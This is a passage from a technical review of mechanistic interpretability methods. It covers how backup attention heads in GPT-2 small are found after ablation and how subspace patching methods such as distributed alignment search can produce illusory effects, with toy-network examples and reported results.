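P has a single-component interaction of −1.4 and a pair interaction with B of +1.4. B's single-component interaction is 0, because noising and denoising B both give 0.2. Screening components by their single-component interaction would therefore find P but not its backup, B.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of components in GPT-2 small. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, as we would expect when one head needs the other's output. They also tested early MLP layers on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the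 separate effects. Earlier work had described these layers mainly as a chain, but the positive interaction shows that they also overlap in function.

A positive pair interaction does not always mean redundancy, however. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover also have positive interactions. The negative head L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 is removed. The interaction is positive because L10H7 does less harm after the removal, not because it has taken over any work. An experimenter should therefore look at the effect before and after the removal as well as at the difference.

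### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect object task, where Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backup name movers. They zero-ablated the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked the rankings against those eight backups. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

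Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best intact-model attribution method among those compared scored 0.665, and single ablation scored 0.603. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting the effects from before it, scored 0.758.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many errors at the top of the list, because non-backups outnumber backups 133 to 8. The top eight heads included four of the known backups, and the top 20 included about six. On an unfamiliar task, the method would give an experimenter a shortlist to test.

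The answer key also favours the method somewhat. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after removing the name movers, so any score that uses the same removal has an advantage. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second key without removing anything. They picked heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy it, then separated the strong contributors from the weak. The three strongest were the known name movers. Five weak ones served as the new backups, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this key, and single ablation scored 0.444.

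The result depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, change in the output distribution and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance, so disturbing the model in general is not enough to reveal the backups. Leaving name movers out of the removed set harms the method less than adding unrelated heads. Removing only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the full set lowered it to 0.74.

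### Freezing the heads that the search finds

A high rank shows that removing a head does more damage after the name movers have been removed, but not that the head changed its output to compensate. To test that, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their ordinary outputs to prevent them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

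The test confirms that the selected heads' response supports the behaviour, but not that the heads are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient score on the intact model caused a loss of 1.36, although none was a known backup. Freezing a negative head can also cause such a loss. With the name movers gone, L10H7 would normally suppress the right name less, but freezing it keeps the suppression at full strength.

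Removing both groups of heads together gives more direct evidence of redundancy. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate effects (0.58). Each group can therefore make up for much of the loss of the other.

### Backups that barely respond

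Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same eight heads individually and found that only some respond when the name movers are removed. The table gives each head's noising effect on the logit difference before and after the removal.

| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| L10H6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
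| L11H9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |

L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of the total growth. L11H2 works against the right answer in the intact model but supports it after the main components are removed. The three heads that hardly change, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, are among the four that behave most like name movers.

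The architecture explains part of this. L9H0 and L9H7 are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and before the third, so their output is exactly the same whether or not the name movers are present. Their effects can grow only if later layers use that output differently.

These results seem to conflict with an AUC of 0.941 for the same eight heads. Gong and colleagues mainly replaced activations with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from a matched prompt with three unrelated names, but this difference is unlikely to be the main reason for the apparent conflict. Conditional co-ablation recovered the backups about equally well with four kinds of replacement, with AUCs from 0.941 to 0.974, although none of the four was a matched prompt with unrelated names. On the greater-than task, all six pairs of early MLP layers had interactions of the same sign under mean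 and resample ablation.

The choice of measure is a more likely explanation. The pair results cover only the logit difference between the two names, whereas conditional co-ablation counts changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect that Gong and colleagues measured lay along the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore rank highly because removing it changes other predictions. Whether a score includes the sign of the effect also matters. L11H2 has the largest signed growth in the table, but the size of its effect shrinks from 0.359 to 0.237, so a score based on the size of the logit difference would count it as a decline.

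When both studies use the logit difference, their averages are compatible. Gong and colleagues found that the average effect of ablating one known backup rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after the name movers were removed. The figures in the table average 0.06 before and 0.19 after. The group responds, but a few heads provide most of the response. Neither study gives both measures for each head under the same replacement, which would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of measure and how much from the choice of replacement. Until then, it is sensible to use the broad score to find candidates and the logit difference to decide which of them back up the behaviour.

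### Weaker results on other circuits

The indirect object task is the only one with a published list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard for other circuits. They used how much of the repair each head carries. After removing a main set, they froze one head at its ordinary output and recorded the further loss:

*repair by u = performance with the main set removed − performance with the main set removed and u frozen*

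They compared this score with the conditional co-ablation ranking for four main sets of heads in GPT-2 small: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads. Testing each set on three prompt templates gave 12 cases. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them, but the mean was only 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The score therefore gives some information about which heads repair the damage but little about how much each one repairs.

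Even with the name movers as the main set, the correlation averaged 0.204. Most heads probably repair almost nothing, which would make much of their order noise. Repair and conditional co-ablation scores also measure different things. In the network from the proof, *b* has an activation of 1 before and after the removal, so freezing it has no effect and its measured repair is zero. But its conditional co-ablation score is high, because the rest of the network starts to use what *b* was already writing.

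A second test covered eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In every model, removing ten further heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads. But it did more damage than removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation in only five of the eight models, and a corrected gradient score did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average. The method therefore beats chance on these models, but it has no clear advantage over methods that use less compute and never remove the main set.

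### Searching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* offers an alternative that does not require a set of main components. It scores every connection using noising and denoising together, so a connection into an OR gate, which noising misses, can still be included in the circuit because of its denoising effect.

The results of noising alone are unstable because they depend on the order of the search. Suppose A and C both feed an OR gate. A greedy search that tests A first finds that removing A does no damage, so it deletes A. When the search reaches C, nothing else supports the gate, so it keeps C. If it had tested C first, it would have kept A instead. Adding the noising and denoising effects removes this dependence on order, because each connection has a large denoising effect.

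Chen and colleagues added the combined score to three search methods and compared circuits with equal numbers of connections on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Deleting the combined circuit from the model did more damage than deleting the one found by noising, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remained. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With a method that learns which connections to keep, circuits of 1,000 connections for the indirect object task differed by about 90 fewer connections on average. The two kinds of circuit performed about equally well when run by themselves, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes the practical benefit of the combined score hard to demonstrate.

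Denoising does surprisingly well at finding the known backups. In the scores that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published for GPT-2 small, seven of the eight rank among the top 16 heads under denoising, and the other, L11H2, ranks 142nd. With the name movers excluded, the ranks give an AUC of about 0.86 for denoising and 0.67 for noising. The comparison with the 0.941 for conditional co-ablation is rough, because that figure comes from different prompts and a different measure. Still, an experimenter who has already denoised every head has a good shortlist of backups without running more experiments. The shortlist will not include backups that are silent in the clean run, and it does not show which component each head backs up.

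### Deleting the circuit and searching again

Another option is to delete the circuit that a search finds, then repeat the search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a task about living and non-living things. A sentence that begins "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

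Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections eliminated more than 90% of the measured preference in every model. Punzo and colleagues then repeated the search with these connections deleted, and separately with the full circuit deleted. They found no strong backup circuit in either case.

This is reasonable evidence that no intact alternative was ready to take over. But the behaviour had collapsed before the second search, so there was little left that a backup could account for. The deletion may also have removed something that any backup would need. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in the circuit, and a later component that could have produced the right answer might depend on it. A fairer test for backups of the components that write the answer would be to delete only those components and leave the earlier ones in place.

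A second search is more useful when the behaviour survives the deletion, as it does without the name movers, because something else must then be producing it. Subtracting each component's score in the intact model from its score after the removal helps distinguish backups from components that were important all along. Gong and colleagues scored heads only after the removal, so their results mixed the two.

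### What gradient scores miss

Patching every component of a large model separately is slow, so many searches use *attribution patching*. This method estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes, give estimates for every component.

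The estimate fails when the output is flat near the ordinary run but changes farther from it. In an OR gate fed by A and C, the slope for each input is zero while the other is active, so attribution patching under noising scores both at zero and keeps neither, whereas the greedy search keeps one. Standard attribution patching had an AUC of 0.650 for identifying the backup components in the indirect object task.

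Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a different failure in four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Ye scored each component by the size of the gradient on its weights, which is a common way to choose which parts of a network to delete, though it is not attribution patching. Some components had large gradients but did little damage when ablated alone. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

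The factor of 14 overstates the redundancy because it compares the drop from ablating the components together with the drop from ablating one, rather than with the sum of the separate drops. Ye counted 35 such attention heads across ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint ablation removed about that many, the separate drops would add up to about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times that. The gradient score correctly gave these components high values, whereas ablating them one at a time made them look unimportant. However, the gradient score could not show that they were interchangeable.

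Researchers have proposed corrections to gradient scores. AtP\* includes a step called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time so that direct and indirect effects of opposite sign are less likely to cancel. GradDrop does not help when the slope is already zero, and it raised the AUC for the backups only from 0.650 to 0.665. Another correction, GIM, changes the backward pass to account for interactions. Gong and colleagues mention GIM as a response to self-repair but do not include it in their comparison.

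Removing the name movers made a much larger difference than correcting the gradient. When Gong and colleagues computed the scores with and without the name movers and ranked heads by how much their scores grew, attribution patching reached 0.911 and AtP\* reached 0.938. With the name movers gone, the output is no longer flat with respect to the backups, so the gradient becomes informative.

### Costs and a stopping rule

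The table lists how many passes each method needs to rank the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. A pass is one run over the whole set of prompts, and the counts exclude the ordinary run. The growth versions of the gradient scores need twice as many passes as the originals.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 141 | 0 | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |
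| AtP\* with GradDrop | 12 | 12 | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing the main set | 142 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Growth in attribution patching | 2 | 2 | 0.911 |
| Sum of pair interactions | 567 | 0 | 0.927 |
| Growth in AtP\* | 24 | 24 | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | 0 | 0.941 |

On one GPU with 48 prompts, conditional co-ablation took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sixteen prompts were enough to reach an AUC of 0.931. These run times make the full method practical for attention heads. For individual neurons, which number in the hundreds of thousands, it makes more sense to rank them by growth in attribution patching scores and confirm the top candidates by ablation.

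The experimenter can then add the confirmed backups to the main set and search again, in case they have backups of their own. The results from the intact model can be reused, so each further round takes about half as much compute as the first.

The total drop in performance is a poor guide to when to stop removing components, because removing more can improve performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is working but lower it once the circuit is removed.

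A better guide is the amount of self-repair left after each round, measured as the gap between the direct and total effects of the removal. The search can stop when this gap is no larger than the amount it varies between samples of prompts. In the two-component network, the gap is 1.4 after removing P and zero after removing both P and B.

By this standard, the eight known backups do not complete the search on the indirect object task. The name movers contribute 2.52 directly to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, a gap of 2.24. The name movers and backups together contribute 3.09, and removing them all lowers it by 1.30, which still leaves a gap of 1.79. Some of this gap comes from the final normalisation and from negative heads that suppress the right name less after the removal, and a search for heads whose effects grow will not explain that part.

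The search therefore also needs a limit for cases where the gap stays open. One sensible choice is to stop when the best remaining candidates grow no more than candidates do after matched random sets are removed, or when removing them disrupts the model's predictions on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues measured that disruption by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are unchanged. Removing the name movers with the top eight heads gave 0.14, and removing them with the next eight gave 0.86. Anyone who stops at such a limit should report the remaining gap, since it shows how much of the compensation is still unexplained.

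## Checking whether the patch itself switched on an unused pathway

Most of the experiments so far replaced the whole output of a head or layer. But models seem to represent many features, such as whether the repeated name came first or second in a sentence, as single directions in activation space, and one component can hold many directions at once. To locate such a feature, an experimenter can patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

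After the patch, the component holds part of one activation and the rest of another, and there may be no input that produces this mixture. If the output changes, the patch may have switched on a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't use in the ordinary run.

### Patching along a direction

Let the *base* prompt be the one the model runs on, and the *source* prompt the one that supplies the replacement. Write *h* and *h′* for the component's activations on the two prompts, and let *v* be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product *v·h* is the activation's value along *v*. The patch is:

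*patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v*

This gives the activation the source's value along *v* and keeps the base's value along every direction perpendicular to *v*. Subspace patching does the same with several directions at once. If those directions span the whole space, it is the same as ordinary patching.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the direction *v* by training. The experimenter writes a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as the position of the repeated name, and works out what the network should answer if that variable took its value from the source prompt. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts *v* to make that answer as probable as possible after the patch. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of prompt pairs on which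 the patched network gives the predicted answer.

A patch along *v* can change the output only if the two activations differ along *v* and later computation responds to a change along *v*. DAS rewards any direction with both properties, even if the difference comes from one part of the direction and the response comes from an unrelated part.

### A three-neuron example

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input. Given a number *x*, its three hidden neurons take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is:

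*output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third*

The output equals *x*, and only the third neuron carries it there. The first neuron varies with the input, but the output ignores it, so it is *disconnected*. The output does depend on the second neuron, but that neuron is 0 on every input, so it is *dormant*. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching gives:

| Patch | First | Second | Third | Output |
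|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None (source) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Third neuron | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First neuron | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row patches along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base's value along *v* is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)*v*, which is (2, 2, 0). The second neuron rises to 2 and adds 4 to the output, which reaches 5, as it does after a patch to the third neuron. But the third neuron is still at 1, and no input sets the second neuron to 2. Patching either the first or second neuron alone would not have changed the output, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second has the same value on both inputs.

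### One direction in the layer 8 MLP

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the repeated name's position, and the name movers, which read that signal. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this MLP's hidden neurons at the last position and another on the residual stream after layer 8. In their tests, the base and source prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and a negative figure means the patch increased the model's preference for the correct name.

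| Patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part of the direction that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Part that it ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increases it. The last two rows show where the effect comes from. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions cannot affect its output. These dimensions form the *null space* of its output weights. The learned direction splits into a part of length 0.65 inside the null space and a part of length 0.75 outside it, close to the equal mix in the three-neuron network. Without the null-space part, the effect falls from 46.7% to 13.5%.

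The residual-stream direction hardly depends on such a part. No earlier component can bypass a patch to the residual stream at the last position, so Makelov and colleagues recommend learning directions there rather than inside an MLP.

The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so simple overfitting does not explain the MLP result. The result also does not depend on what the MLP learned. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They argue that most MLP layers between two communicating components will contain such a direction. The layer's input carries the feature, so some combination of hidden neurons will vary with it, and the output weights can write in almost any direction that a later component reads.

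### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such patches change the output but reject the word "illusion". They think the effects reflect how networks represent information across many neurons.

Their main technical objection is that removing the null-space part also makes good directions look illusory. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is the direction (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so this test makes the neuron look illusory even though it carries the signal.

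That figure comes from leaving the remaining part at its shorter length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, removes the discrepancy and brings the output all the way to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. The objection still applies in another form, because rescaling has the same effect on the mixed direction. This network has a single output, which depends on only one direction, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The test therefore cannot distinguish them here at either length. It can do more in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

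The reply also points out that the toy network has more than one correct description. One alternative divides it into the mixed direction, the direction at right angles to it in the plane of the first two neurons, and the third neuron. These contribute *x*, −*x* and *x* to the output, respectively. In this description, the mixed direction carries a real copy of the input, which a second copy cancels, and the patch changes only one of the two copies.

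Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but doubt that it fits trained models. For it to fit, strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and the random-weight result suggests that these directions exist regardless of what the layer has learned. They also concede that their view treats heads and MLP layers as meaningful units, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define the true explanation of a network.

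The disagreement is partly about how strong the evidence is. The MLP patch changed the preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This objection is weaker for the indirect object task, where the logit difference is normally much larger, so halving it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components usually share such a signal, and three components with effects of this size would reverse the answer.

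The criticism of a second experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that switched the model's answer about one fact to its answer about another, such as from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so, as Wu and colleagues object, the result may show only that a patch can make the model return the source's answer.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 mainly represents name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the interchange intervention accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about whether an effect along a route that natural inputs do not drive counts as evidence about the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues treat it as misleading, because an explanation should describe what the model does on its inputs. Wu and colleagues would regard confirmed cases as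 "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The line between the camps is not sharp, since Atticus Geiger is an author of the reply and also of the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Separating use from capacity resolves much of the dispute. The MLP patch shows that the layer can influence which name the model chooses, but not that it does so in an unpatched run. If a random layer in the same place can also influence the choice, even that capacity is less informative than it seems.

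### States that no natural input produces

The second neuron's value of 2 is an example of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often produce internal states unlike any that arise from natural inputs. Suppose a class of inputs gives states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this.

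They also compared natural states in language models with states altered by three methods. The first was a variant of DAS, the second added the difference between two classes' average activations, and the third passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few learned features. With all three methods, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

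A small classifier shows how such a state can mislead. Its input is a vector of four numbers, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), and three units compute:

*unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)*

*unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)*

*unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)*

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A.

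| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the network's classification to A, but through different units. The first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. The second works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. An experimenter who looked only at the outputs would count both as evidence that the network uses this difference to tell the classes apart.

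Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect remains. The effect disappears in the first case, as it should, but it also disappears in the second. In both cases, the patched state moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which the network does not classify as an A. This check can therefore reject a change that works through a unit the network does use.

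### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues describe two kinds of unnatural state that don't mislead researchers. In one, the state differs from natural ones only along directions that later computation ignores. In the other, the patch combines values that never occur together but stay on the same side of every boundary that matters to later computation. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference, even if 1 never occurs alongside the rest of that state.

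Harmful departures activate a hidden pathway, as in the first case above, and can also have effects that the original test does not show. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to the classifier. The patched state from the first case still gives A when the context input is 0.5, but gives C when it is 0.9. None of the natural states gives C at either value. A patch that looks successful on one set of prompts may therefore behave differently on another.

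Whether a departure weakens the evidence also depends on the claim. The first patch is good evidence that adding this vector can turn a B into an A, but poor evidence about how the network recognises a natural A.

Distance from natural states is not enough to identify the harmful cases. In the three-neuron network, all natural states lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 from that line. The mixed patch, which works through the dormant neuron, gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer to the line, at a distance of 2.4.

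Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent these departures during training. For each pair of prompts, they averaged natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. They added a term to the DAS loss that penalises differences in position or direction between the patched state and this average. On a Llama-based language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

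They also tested a version that replaces the usual DAS loss and applies the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, the distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell the two apart. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and the language-model dataset had so few that the researchers had to generate one for each patch. The evidence for better transfer comes only from artificial data.

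### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the indirect object experiment, patching the learned residual-stream direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. Patching a learned direction commonly has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that a method isolates a feature more cleanly.

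Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that it need not be. Let Δ = *h′* − *h* be the change in the state from base to source, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the slope of the output along each direction. Ignoring curvature, patching along a direction *d* changes the output by:

*effect along d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)*

These effects sum to *w·Δ*, the effect of patching the whole state, when added over a full set of perpendicular directions. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. The sum is exact in the three-neuron network, where the mixed direction adds 4 to the output, the perpendicular direction in the same plane subtracts 4, and the third neuron adds 4, for a total of 4.

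A two-dimensional example shows how patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole state. Suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is *w* = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the state changes. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* changes the output by 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because its patch also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. As in the illusion, this direction mixes a part that varies between the prompts with a part that affects the output.

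The halfway direction always gives the largest effect. When the whole-state effect is positive and θ is the angle between Δ and *w*:

*largest effect of one direction ÷ whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)*

The ratio is 1 when the two point the same way and 1.5 when they are 60° apart. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° in the last state before the output. At that angle, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

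### How the training objective selects the direction

Cross-entropy keeps falling until the model is certain of the source's answer, and the model is usually less certain than that on the source prompt itself. Training DAS on cross-entropy therefore rewards patches with larger effects than the network produces by itself, which pushes DAS towards the halfway direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the loss used to train DAS. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt (the "full effect"). Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they examined the 1,124 combinations of model and task in which some direction could reliably exceed the full effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times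 the full effect across models. When they instead trained DAS from the same starting points to match the full effect, using a squared error, its effect differed from the full effect by a median of 3.0%.

The excess might instead arise because the whole-state patch also carries a second feature that works against the first, and DAS does better by leaving it out. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, for instance, the subject changes from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed only the number, and the excess was about as large as before.

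Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part tested in six smaller models. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

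Much of the excess came from attention. A learned direction can make the last position attend more strongly to the patched position, even when the whole-state patch leaves that attention unchanged. With all later attention patterns held at their base values, DAS lost 58% of its total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

Training a direction with a squared error can still exaggerate its effect if the target is wrong. Most places inside the network carry only part of the full effect, so patching a direction trained to match the full effect again had a larger effect than patching the whole state there. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect at the same place came close to it. The difference between the average states of two classes, which needs no such training, also came close.

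The theory is less exact here than just before the output. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. But the comparison with the whole-state patch uses two measured effects, so it does not depend on the theory.

### The checks in order

One way to check is to compare the learned patch with a whole-state patch at the same place, which takes only a few more runs per prompt pair. The table gives examples from a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, measured as multiples of the full effect. The first three rows are for a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", and the last is for a different sentence. The whole-state figures allow for patching one other part of the sentence at the same time.

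| Patched state | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", the effects of patching the learned direction and the whole state agree. At "cherished", the learned direction has more than eight times the effect of the whole state, and nearly all of the excess depends on changed attention. At "very", the learned direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses that position. The excess in each case is attributable to the trained direction unless other evidence links it to the ordinary run. But agreement does not prove that the direction is correct, since the mixed direction in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

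One check is to remove the part of the patching direction that does not affect later computation, rescale the rest to length 1, and patch along it. A large drop in the patch's effect, like the one from 46.7% to 13.5%, suggests that the effect relied on variation the model does not use. For an MLP, the part to remove can be computed from the output weights. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no direction without an effect on later components, so they used the directions that do not affect the three name movers' queries. That substitute requires already knowing which components read the signal.

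**One check is to compare the spread of natural activations along the two parts.** If the ignored part separates the two kinds of prompt and the remaining part barely does, the patch is probably driving the remaining part beyond its usual range. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the layer 8 MLP. Wu and colleagues rightly object that activations can correlate with a feature without affecting the output, so the comparison is only useful alongside patching. Makelov and colleagues strengthened it by measuring the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. That output depended only weakly on name position in ordinary runs, but strongly after the patch.

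None of these three checks distinguishes the mixed direction from the third neuron in the three-neuron network. Patching either one has the same effect as patching the whole state. Removing the ignored part of each leaves the same direction, so the natural spread is also the same.

**An experimenter can look for units that are active only under the patch.** They record each later neuron's range on natural prompts, then run the patch again while holding any neuron that left its range at a natural value. In the three-neuron network, the neurons to check are the patched ones. The patch moves the second neuron from 0 to 2, and holding it at 0 returns the output from 5 to 1. Patching the third neuron takes no neuron outside its range. In the classifier, holding unit 3 at 0 cancels the effect of the first patch but not the second. The move towards natural A states did not separate the two patches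 in this way.

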